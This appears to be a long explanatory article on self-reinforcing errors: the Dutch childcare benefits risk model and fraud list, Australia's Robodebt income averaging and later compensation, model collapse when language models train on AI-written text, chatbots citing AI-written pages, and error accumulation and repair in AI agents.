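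One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. Low income was another, according to the newspaper Trouw, as cited in the AI Incident Database. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor, and that the Data Protection Authority had not established that officials ended anyone's benefits because of nationality. Amnesty replied that the discrimination happened earlier, when the model selected people for investigation. Amnesty's argument is stronger, because selection alone was enough to stop a family's payments, whatever the official decided later. In December 2021 the Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

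Officials also searched by nationality without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

### From a missing payment to a full repayment

Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If they paid this share late or incompletely, or if the childcare contract lacked a signature, the tax administration could reclaim the entire benefit and end future payments. For example, a low-income family with childcare costs of €8,000 might receive 96 per cent of them, or €7,680, and have to pay the other €320 itself. If the family paid only €220, a proportional rule would reclaim 96 per cent of the missing €100, or €96. Under the tax administration's rule, the family would have to repay €7,680, which is 80 times as much.

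A second rule then applied to people whom officials had labelled fraudsters. If they had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the tax administration also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" against them, without checking whether this was true. Parents with that label could not repay in instalments. In the example, the low-income family is above the €3,000 threshold. A high-income family with the same childcare costs and the same missing €100 would have received 33.3 per cent of those costs, about €2,660, and would be below the threshold.

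The debt collectors therefore received a label that described a parent's intentions but actually reflected the size of the debt. According to Amnesty International, the tax administration used the threshold only to process thousands of requests for instalment plans faster. The label also affected other benefits. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), a government progress report on compensation, counts about 4,800 people who have received payments because of similar false accusations over housing, healthcare or child benefits. The tax administration had denied them a personal payment plan or refused to cooperate in settling their debts.

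Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer, so they could not send the missing document or show that nothing was missing. They also did not know that a model had selected them for review. The reviewing official could clear an application but did not know the reasons for its score.

### The fraud signal list

The tax administration also kept a database of signs of possible fraud, the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV). Staff used it from 2013 until early 2020, and it came to include more than 270,000 people. They recorded both suspicions and requests for information from other public bodies, so a question about someone could put that person on a fraud list.

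In April 2022 the Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over the FSV. The authority found that the list had no legal basis, that it contained inaccurate and outdated entries, and that staff had kept entries for too long. People on the list could lose access to payment plans and debt restructuring. The accountancy firm PwC, which the finance ministry hired to examine the list's effects, found that information from it had also reached other public bodies. An official there might see that the tax administration had a fraud signal about someone, but not whether anyone had investigated it. People on the list could not correct their entries because they didn't know it existed.

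The FSV and the risk model were separate systems, though accounts of the scandal often treat them as one. The model scored childcare benefit applications, while the FSV stored suspicions about taxpayers and benefit recipients of all kinds. Either system could harm a family on its own.

### Whether the model learned from its own flags

The Data Protection Authority described the risk model as self-learning, meaning it could adjust to new data without a programmer changing it. Its builders had also trained it on the tax administration's own past decisions. A feedback loop was therefore possible, but it would have formed only if applications that the model selected and officials then judged incorrect had been used as new training examples. Amnesty International warns that self-learning systems may amplify bias, but it does not measure how the scores changed from year to year.

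Suppose Dutch and non-Dutch parents each submit 1,000 applications, and 100 in each group contain a mistake. The model sends 300 non-Dutch and 100 Dutch applications for review, choosing no better than chance within each group. Reviewers find mistakes in 30 of the non-Dutch applications and 10 of the Dutch ones. If the next model treats the automatically approved applications as correct, it will wrongly estimate that non-Dutch parents make three times as many mistakes, and it will again send three times as many of their applications for review. The original imbalance persists, as it does in the police patrol model with two equally dangerous areas. If the builders instead count mistakes per application reviewed, both groups have a rate of 10 per cent and the distortion disappears. It is unclear from Amnesty's account which method the tax administration used.

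The training labels may also have been wrong, though this too is an inference. Parents often could not find out which document was missing, so some valid applications probably stayed on file as incorrect. In that case, the parents' failure to supply the document, which the tax administration had caused, would count as evidence against later applicants who resembled them.

The tax administration had made citizenship a risk factor, so a single use of the model was enough to harm non-Dutch parents by directing more checks at them, even without a feedback loop. Palmen reports that by the end of 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 individual complaints. It found prohibited indirect discrimination in 27 of them, direct discrimination in one and no discrimination in three. These figures do not give a rate for the whole system, because parents who complain are not a random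 sample.

### Dutch justifications and warnings

The government presented its strict approach as a defence against organised abuse of a benefit that it paid in advance. The tax administration also argued that the law required it to reclaim the whole benefit if parents could not account for all their costs. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this reading until October 2019, so for years judges upheld the rule when parents appealed.

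*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the report of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, concluded that parents accused of fraud had had no chance of proving their innocence for many years. It held the government, parliament and the administrative courts responsible. It also described a financial incentive, since the tax administration had to recover enough money from the people it accused to cover the cost of its fraud detection. A wrongful demand for €7,680 counted towards this target as much as a justified one, so meeting the target did not show whether the demands were correct. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

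Several people had found the error much earlier. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman published a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. Both warnings concerned particular families, and the office kept the rules that had led to their treatment.

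### Robodebt's averaging error

In July 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began checking welfare payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. It compared the annual earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with the earnings that people had declared to the department each fortnight while on benefits. If the two seemed not to match, the department asked the person to explain. When it got no payslips or other evidence, it spread the annual earnings evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

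Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then spends 13 fortnights unemployed and on benefits. Averaging her annual earnings of $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have earned $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she truthfully reported no income, a total of $13,000 in undeclared income.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, as a simplification, that the benefit is $550 a fortnight and recipients lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above $100. Earnings of $1,000 a fortnight would reduce the benefit by $450. Over 13 fortnights, the department would claim $5,850 from someone who owed nothing. The scheme often added a 10 per cent recovery fee, which would bring the total to $6,435.

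The tax office's total and the woman's report were both correct. The mistake came from dividing the total evenly across the year, which works only if a person earns the same amount all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, points out that this is unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours. It is especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry into the scheme, also found averaging inconsistent with decades of policy on benefits and part-time work. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls warning about the method in 2017 and thinking the department couldn't possibly have used it.

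Averaging can also err in a person's favour. If someone earns nothing in one fortnight and $200 in the next, the simplified rules reduce the second payment by $50. Averaging the income to $100 a fortnight would reduce neither payment. But the scheme looked for overpayments, so it would send no letter about this kind of mistake, though it raised debts from mistakes in the other direction.

### Collectors and tax refunds

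The department sent people notices of the debts it had calculated and passed some of the debts to private collection companies. A collector received a name and an amount owed to the Commonwealth, but had neither the payslips nor the means to recalculate the benefit. The department could also instruct the tax office to hand over a person's tax refund. The tax office was then collecting a debt that the department had calculated from the tax office's own annual income figure.

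Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, went to the Federal Court to challenge a debt calculated from averaged income. The department had claimed about $2,750 and taken her tax refund of about $1,700. When it recalculated with her actual earnings, it found that she owed $1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no proper basis and announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

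| Output | Who produced it | Who received it | What the recipient could not see | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Dutch risk model | Reviewing official | Which factors had raised the score | The official, by approving the application |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | Dutch tax administration, using a threshold | Debt collection staff | That nobody had checked the parent's intentions | The tax administration |
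| FSV entry | Dutch tax staff | Colleagues and other public bodies | Whether anyone had investigated the suspicion | The tax administration |
| Averaged income | Department of Human Services | The department's debt calculation | When the person had earned the money | The benefit recipient, with old payslips |
| Debt | Department of Human Services | Private collectors and the tax office | That the debt rested on an average | The department or a tribunal |

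In Australia, benefit recipients were best placed to correct the mistake, but many no longer had the evidence to do so. A letter sent in 2016 could concern earnings from 2010, and by then the employer might have closed or a payslip gone missing. Before Robodebt, department staff had normally asked employers for the records. The new scheme left this to recipients and treated a missing reply as agreement with the average.

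### Australian justifications and the Royal Commission

Ministers defended Robodebt as a way to recover taxpayers' money from people who had been overpaid. They also said that governments of both main parties had compared welfare and tax records for many years. This was true, and such comparisons can reasonably identify cases worth checking, but Robodebt also treated average income as proof of a debt.

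The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging did not give accurate results or comply with the law. In late 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services' own lawyers advised that the method did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 did not say so. In its preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commission blamed a rushed start, a lack of interest in whether the scheme was legal, and public servants' eagerness to please ministers who wanted savings.

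By then the robodebt scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours of hearings to establish how this had happened.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes numerous decisions against averaging at the first level of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. These decisions were not public, and the department did not appeal against them, so no higher court ruled on the method. The department could cancel one person's debt and keep calculating everyone else's in the same way. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which quotes the commission's report at length, highlights its damning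 comments on the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner, whose job was to catch such failures. Under the error rule, each tribunal decision removed part of the accumulated error but left u, the new error in each cycle, unchanged.

### Dutch compensation in 2026

The Dutch rule applied one threshold to thousands of parents, but to undo the results, the government has had to examine what happened to each parent in each year. Palmen reports that by the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation, and officials had completed about 99.5 per cent of the assessments and recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average award is €40,418.

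The recovery organisation had 1,889 full-time positions filled at that date. Its total budget for 2020 to 2028 is €11.3 billion, or about €258,000 for each recognised parent. This is more than six times the average award, but the budget also covers children, former partners, cancelled debts, additional damage and administration. Delays increase the cost because part of each award grows by €500 for every half-year until the decision. The government also owes interest on most payments because it made them late.

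There have also been mistakes in the compensation process. A quick first test missed about 14,740 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, a third of the total. People had filed 19,903 objections by the end of 2025, and officials had dealt with 11,200 of them. Where they issued a formal decision, they upheld 37 per cent of the objections fully or partly.

The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the finance ministry had also made the opposite mistake, wrongly recognising at least 20,000 parents as victims. Its estimate came from seven people closely involved in the assessments, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If they are right, nearly half of the recognised parents should not have qualified. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed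 help for real victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back, which is understandable after a scandal about repayment demands but leaves the mistake uncorrected.

Parents with losses above the standard award can claim additional damages. By March 2026 about 19,000 had done so and 3,300 had a settlement or decision, according to government answers published on berthub.eu. The foundation that handles many of these claims was completing about 300 a month in September. It would need to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

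The compensation rules do not cover some consequences. Authorities took some victims' children into care, and parents expected a new review of those decisions. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not take place for now, despite an earlier promise. On 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to one victim's children, who had brought the case themselves. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling on 3 December in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026). Until now, children have received a fixed sum of up to €10,000. By the end of 2025, 115,368 of the 122,715 children known to the recovery organisation had been paid.

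### Australian compensation in 2026

Robodebt was easier to reverse, because the government could identify the debts that rested on averaging and cancel or refund them together. In 2020 it agreed to do this and to pay $112 million in compensation, in effect interest on the money it had held. People who suffered in other ways waited much longer. A second group action, using evidence from the Royal Commission, led to a further settlement of $475 million in September 2025, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. By then, more than six and a half years had passed since the government stopped using averages as its only evidence, longer than the scheme had lasted (less than four and a half years).

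SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, about 1.4 times the value of the unlawful debts. In August the company that financed the lawsuit appealed over its share of the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

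About 125,000 people are due to receive compensation, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Many may still be on benefits, and under the ordinary rules a large payment could have counted as income and reduced their benefits. Parliament therefore passed a law in September 2026 that exempts the payments from the income test (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

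## AI-written text returning to language models

A *language model* is a program that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers first *pre-train* a model on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and then *fine-tune* it on smaller, selected sets of examples.

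People publish much of what language models write, and it can become input again. Developers may collect it as training text for a later model, or a chatbot with a search tool may find an AI-written page and use it as evidence for an answer. The text often arrives without a record of where it came from, as did the debts sent to Robodebt's collectors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a manual audit of 200 newspaper articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written, in which 94 per cent of the publishers had not disclosed any use of AI.

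### A bell curve refitted to its own output

A bell curve can stand in for the language model. Suppose the heights of a country's adults average 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm and therefore a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 100 cm². The first "model" is a curve fitted to the heights of 100 people. A computer then draws 100 random heights from that curve, fits a second curve to them, and repeats the process with each new curve.

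A sample's own mean always lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. The variance measured around it therefore comes out too small, by 1 per cent on average for 100 samples, and each generation repeats the loss:

expected variance after t generations = 100 × 0.99^t

This reduces the variance to 36.6 after 100 generations and to 13.4, about 13 per cent of the original, after 200. In the real population, about one adult in 44 is taller than 190 cm. In a normal distribution with a mean of 170 cm and a variance of 13.4, the proportion is about one in 40 million.

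The mean also drifts. Each sample's average differs from the curve's mean by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the next generation uses that average as its mean. Nothing pulls the mean back to 170 cm, so the gain is 1, as in the patrol model with two equally dangerous areas.

Statisticians usually correct the 1 per cent loss by dividing by 99 instead of 100. This keeps the expected variance at 100, but almost every individual chain of models still loses its spread. After 200 generations a typical chain has about 13 per cent of its variance left, compared with about 2 per cent without the correction. A few chains with very large variances keep the average at 100. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single chain matters more than the average, because developers can't afford to train many chains of large models.

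### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published the first prominent experiment of this kind on language models. They define *model collapse* as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next one's training data, so that later models misrepresent reality. The models first lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

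The team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token block of those articles and had it write the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the cycle for several generations.

The researchers measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each next token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning the first model on real articles cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. Later models, trained on generated text, still learned part of the task but scored worse than the first. They increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while the fifth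 generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers mixed a random 10 per cent of the original articles into each generation's data, performance fell only slightly.

Part of the loss may come from how the text was generated. The team used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that settings favouring probable tokens remove rare text from the generated data, and beam search should have a similar effect.

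### Replacing data and accumulating it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most such experiments *replace* the data by training each model only on its predecessor's output. This keeps the training set the same size, which makes the generations easy to compare. But developers' training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and presumably mix human and AI-written text. The team therefore also let data *accumulate*, adding each new batch of generated text to the original data and all earlier batches.

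Researchers trained sequences of small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When they replaced the training data with text generated by the previous model, the error on unseen stories rose with each generation, and an eighth-generation model wrote phrases such as "how much she lovedk." When they added the generated text to the existing data instead, the error stayed level or fell. The larger training set did not fully explain this difference, because models trained on ever larger amounts of purely generated text still got worse, though more slowly. Models that generate the shapes of molecules showed the same contrast. For models that generate pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it.

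The language test was easy because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories at kindergarten level, so there was little rare material to lose.

The paper also proves this contrast for linear models, the simplest kind of statistical model. Their error grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replace the old, but never exceeds a fixed limit when the data accumulate. Accumulation limits the error because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. In the bell curve example, the 200th batch is only a two-hundredth of the total, so its random errors have little effect.

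| Data for each new curve | Expected variance after 200 generations |
|---|---|
| The last curve's 100 samples | 13% of the original |
| Samples from the last curve only, 100 more each generation | 94% |
| The original 100 heights and every later batch | 98% |

In the last row, only one height in 200 is real by the end, so a small share of real data does not by itself cause collapse. But accumulating generated data doesn't make the estimated mean more accurate. The first curve's mean is typically wrong by 1.0 cm. After 200 generations, with 20,000 heights in the pool, it is wrong by 1.3 cm. With 20,000 real heights, the error would have been 0.07 cm.

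This helps to reconcile Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result with a more pessimistic one, known as *strong model collapse*. According to a survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), that work proves that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data in a training set can stop a model from improving as the data grow. A model's error can stay within a limit even when more data no longer reduces it.

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer worked on both the review and Gerstgrasser's accumulation study,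 so the review is not an independent check.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that model output replaces earlier data, because that data stays online after a model is trained. More realistically, a developer trains each model on a fixed-size sample of a growing pool. In experiments of that kind, the error seemed to level off, but when they wrote, nobody had proved that it must.

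### Rare facts go first

Complete collapse would take a very long time at the scale of the web. If a model repeatedly resamples a list of possible outcomes, the number of generations before only one remains grows in proportion to the number of samples. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that there are about a quadrillion tokens of public text, and calculate that developers could train trillions of models before they noticed the start of complete collapse.

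Rare material can disappear in a single generation. Suppose a fact appears in one of a million sentences, and a model that has learned every frequency perfectly writes a million new ones. The chance that none contains the fact is 37 per cent. If the fact had appeared five times, the chance would be 0.7 per cent. Keeping the old sentences prevents this loss, unless the developer trains on a sample that leaves the fact out.

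The face pictures showed a milder version even with accumulation. Later models still generated both men and women but seemed to have stopped generating glasses and accessories. Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to lose some rare data, though they can't say how much, and warn that the harm often falls on minority groups. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tests whether social biases grow or shrink when models are repeatedly retrained on synthetic biographies, with models retrained on human data for comparison.

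### Synthetic data that someone has checked

The bell curve deteriorates because no new information enters the loop. Checking a model's output can add some. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 600 work. If a developer trains the next model on all of them, 40 per cent of the training examples are wrong. If the developer first runs tests that pass 98 per cent of working programs and 5 per cent of broken ones, and keeps only those that pass, 588 working and 20 broken programs remain, so only about 3 per cent of the examples are wrong.

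In 2024, Meta's engineers reported that training the smaller Llama 3 models on coding examples written by the largest one improved them, but training the largest model on its own examples didn't help and could make it worse. They avoided this problem by running the generated code and using the results to correct it.

Such checks are easiest for programs and mathematics, where a computer can test the answer. An essay on medieval trade has no equivalent test, and a second model used as a judge may make the same errors as the first. Checking can also narrow the data. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 easy problems and 50 of 1,000 hard ones, the solutions that pass may all be correct, but about 95 per cent of them will be for easy problems, so the developer would have to rebalance the set.

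Developers differ in how carefully they handle AI-written text from the web. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, describe responses including data cleaning, watermarking (hidden statistical marks that identify a model's text), policies on synthetic data and, in some cases, "blissful ignorance." Their theoretical results support cleaning, watermarking and filtering in some settings and show that these can fail in others. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading laboratories have already collected large amounts of human-written text from before AI writing became common.

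Other recent theory finds that synthetic data need not cause collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model collapses if any chain of training data leads to it from a model without a stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can avoid collapse if the model that generated the text learned only from stable sources. To apply this, a developer would need to know where a text came from, which web pages rarely show. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, successive learners trained on generated data settle on a well-structured dataset instead of deteriorating, although the networks are much simpler than language models.

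### How much of the web is AI-written

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use as a source of training text. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. The share was 32.8 per cent for English-only pages and 17.0 per cent for pages with no English.

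Programs that detect AI writing flag some human text and miss some AI text, so the team corrected for both errors. Almost any flagged page from before 2022 must be a false alarm, and their main detector flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from that period. In tests on labelled samples, it caught about 72 per cent of fully AI-written English text but only 36 per cent of AI text in other languages, so the non-English estimate is less certain.

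AI text was most common on sites with few links from important sites, such as those of small businesses and clubs. The two least-linked groups accounted for 79 per cent of the growth in AI text since late 2021. The share was 11.6 per cent on the most-linked sites, so a developer who favours them will collect less AI text.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used the same archive and detector but found AI text on only 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026. Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of text, about 58 per cent of the archive, and corrected for missed AI text. If all the pages Pew flagged passed that length test, the same two adjustments would raise its figure to roughly 24 per cent, still below 32.8 per cent. Pew also seems to have used a stricter cut-off, since it flagged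 only about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT.

Studies of new pages find higher shares of AI-written text than studies of all pages, because much of the web dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages when the Internet Archive first saved them. Graphite, a marketing firm, looked only at articles in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* and found that the AI share had been flat, at about half, since early 2025. A constant share of new articles can still raise the share among all pages, but it doesn't explain why that rise has sped up.

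| Study | AI-written share | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 24% | Pages online in August 2026 | Short posts, apps, pages behind logins |
| Pew Research Center | 10% | English pages online in July 2026 | AI text that the detector overlooks |
| Pew Research Center | 35% | Pages in that sample dated after ChatGPT's release | The 85 to 90% of pages without a date |
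| Dolezal and colleagues | 35% | New English pages by mid-2025 | Pages with no paragraph of 100 words |
| Graphite | 50% | New English articles in early 2026 | Other kinds of page, and possibly AI drafts that people rewrote |

Detectors recognise a style of writing, so their results don't show whether a page is true or whether a developer used it for training. Dolezal and colleagues had 50 people check factual claims from the pages, and found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month and the rate of false claims. They did find that pairs of AI-written pages were 33 per cent more similar in meaning than pairs of other pages.

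The accuracy test was weak because it compared monthly averages over less than three years, so it could detect only a fairly strong link. It also counted a claim as false only if reliable evidence contradicted it, so it would miss an invented event that nobody had written about. The newspaper study compared individual articles and found that those flagged as AI-written were 8.2 times as likely to contain made-up claims as those labelled human-written.

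### Chatbots that cite AI-written pages

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a chatbot searches for documents, adds their text to the user's question and writes an answer from both. An AI-written error on a page can therefore return to a language model as soon as a search finds that page, without any retraining.

In March 2023, the technology news site The Verge reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had wrongly told users that Google had shut down its chatbot, Bard. Bing cited a news article about a tweet in which Bard had made the same claim, based on a joke in an online forum. The error passed from one company's chatbot to another's, and the news article made it look better supported than it was. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens.

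In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the sources ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions. A detector classified 38.9 per cent of them as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7 per cent in June. The June figure was 45.8 per cent for questions that compare products, places or people, and 27.5 per cent for more general ones. Druck and Smith work at Graphite, which had earlier reported that AI-written articles largely do not appear in ChatGPT or Google. The two findings are hard to reconcile, though the earlier one may be out of date or the studies may have used different questions. The questions in *RAG Collapse* came largely from search keywords and a marketing tool, so they may not represent what people usually ask.

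The researchers then simulated the loop. A model answered a question ten times using real web sources, and they had it turn one of its answers into an online article. The article replaced one of the sources, the model answered ten more times, and the cycle repeated. In other versions, the new articles replaced every source at once or joined a pool that the model searched. The researchers counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things or, for general questions, were paraphrases of one another.

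By that measure, 79.6 per cent of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse, while about 8 per cent had met the definition at the start. Answers did not collapse in a control run without the model's own articles. After one of the model's articles replaced a single source, answers to 22.8 per cent of the comparison questions had collapsed, against 28.7 per cent when the model's articles had replaced every source. The models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the sources would predict, even after the researchers allowed for quality.

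Chance partly determined which answers survived, as in the patrol urn. Nine runs of a question about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, ended with different lists. When the question was about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start and in none at the end.

The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of the effect. In two of the three versions, the model always received its own articles, and people published nothing new during any of them. On the real web, pages by many people and several different models compete for a place in the search results.

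They also measure sameness rather than error. Druck and Smith left out purely factual questions, since a user would want ten identical answers to a question with one right answer. To measure how often chatbots repeat AI-written errors, researchers would need to ask questions with known answers and place false AI-written pages among the search results.

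## AI agents that act on their own earlier output

An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a program that runs code, to carry out a task step by step. At each step, the model reads the goal and what has happened so far, chooses an action and gets back a result, such as a web page or an error message. Its choice at step 50 therefore depends on what it wrote at steps 1 to 49. An agent can act on its own error seconds after making it, whereas a chatbot's error usually reaches another model only after someone publishes it.

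An agent's output becomes input in three ways. During a task, the agent adds every action and result to a *running record*, which it rereads before each step. After the task, some agents save notes or whole runs in a *memory* and look them up when a similar task arrives. When several agents share the work, one agent's message becomes part of another's input.

### One misread invoice

Suppose a firm asks an agent to report its spending for the year. A supplier charged $18,400 each quarter, but the agent misreads the last invoice as $81,400. It writes this figure into its running record and calculates a total of $136,600 instead of $73,600. Later steps use the total without rechecking the invoice. The agent concludes that the supplier is far over budget and drafts an email asking for an explanation. Its arithmetic is correct, and no tool returns an error, because $81,400 is a valid amount.

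At the end of the task, the agent saves a note that the supplier costs about $136,600 a year. Next year it builds the budget from that note and may query correct invoices because they look too low. If the agent works in a team, it also sends the total to a second agent, which writes the report, and a third agent checks the report against the first agent's message. The figures match, so all three agents agree, though only one has read an invoice.

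Anyone who opens the invoice can correct the figure, but by then the mistake is also in the record, the memory, the report and the email, and correcting one copy leaves the others wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this problem *history error accumulation* when it occurs in an agent's running record. It describes agents that reuse a wrong table or a mistaken assumption as if it were correct, and patch the later work instead of rechecking the table or assumption.

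### A hundred steps at 99 per cent

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps without error is p^n. At 99 per cent reliability per step, that chance is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. A check that catches and corrects nine errors in ten cuts the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step, which raises the chance for 100 steps to 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent.

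Voting can reduce errors further. If the agent makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer, it goes wrong on about 0.03 per cent of steps, and 97 per cent of 100-step runs contain no error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting to complete a 20-disk puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. This worked because the model's errors varied enough between attempts to be outvoted. If a smudged digit makes all three attempts read $81,400, the majority answer will still be wrong.

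The formula also assumes that any error ruins the run. Agents have become good enough at repairing their errors to make this a poor assumption.

### Errors that agents repair

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and worked across several programs. Two language models separately identified the errors, and three researchers checked the results. Without outside help, agents repaired 54.8 per cent of 1,202 errors in one set of computer tasks and 32.8 per cent of 201 errors in a set of web tasks. In one run, an agent typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the airline's form, noticed a step later and reopened the airline's site. Half of the repairs took at most two steps in the computer tasks and three in the web tasks, though one took 78.

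Repairing 54.8 per cent of errors is a weak check. If an agent makes an error on 1 per cent of steps and repairs 54.8 per cent of those errors, 64 per cent of 100-step runs end with no unrepaired error, compared with 37 per cent without repairs. On the same tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8 per cent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4 per cent.

Unrepaired errors do not always prevent an agent from completing its task. Agents completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks in which they made errors and repaired none of them, 18.0 per cent of those in which they repaired some, and 60.0 per cent of those in which they repaired all. Repairs probably caused part of that difference, but an easy task also makes both repair and completion more likely.

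Errors are not independent. After repairing an error, agents repaired 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type and 47.5 per cent of those of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked. A simpler explanation is that the types of error an agent has already repaired are probably easy to repair.

*LH-Bench* (2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that turned visual designs into working web pages. The 96 runs contained 590 errors, about six each, and the agents repaired 70.3 per cent of them. Of the 96 runs, 78 got as far as deploying a page, though a deployed page may still have faults. If any single error had been fatal, and errors had fallen at random across the runs, only about one run in 500 would have succeeded.

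Agents' success at repairing errors depended heavily on the error message. When a tool reported exactly what was wrong, as a compiler does for faulty code, agents repaired more than 85 per cent of errors. When they received an ambiguous signal about settings, they repaired 17 per cent. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, found the same weakness. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, although one model had 468 building sites rejected before it placed seven successfully. Agents did much worse when nothing signalled that they had left out a step or detail.

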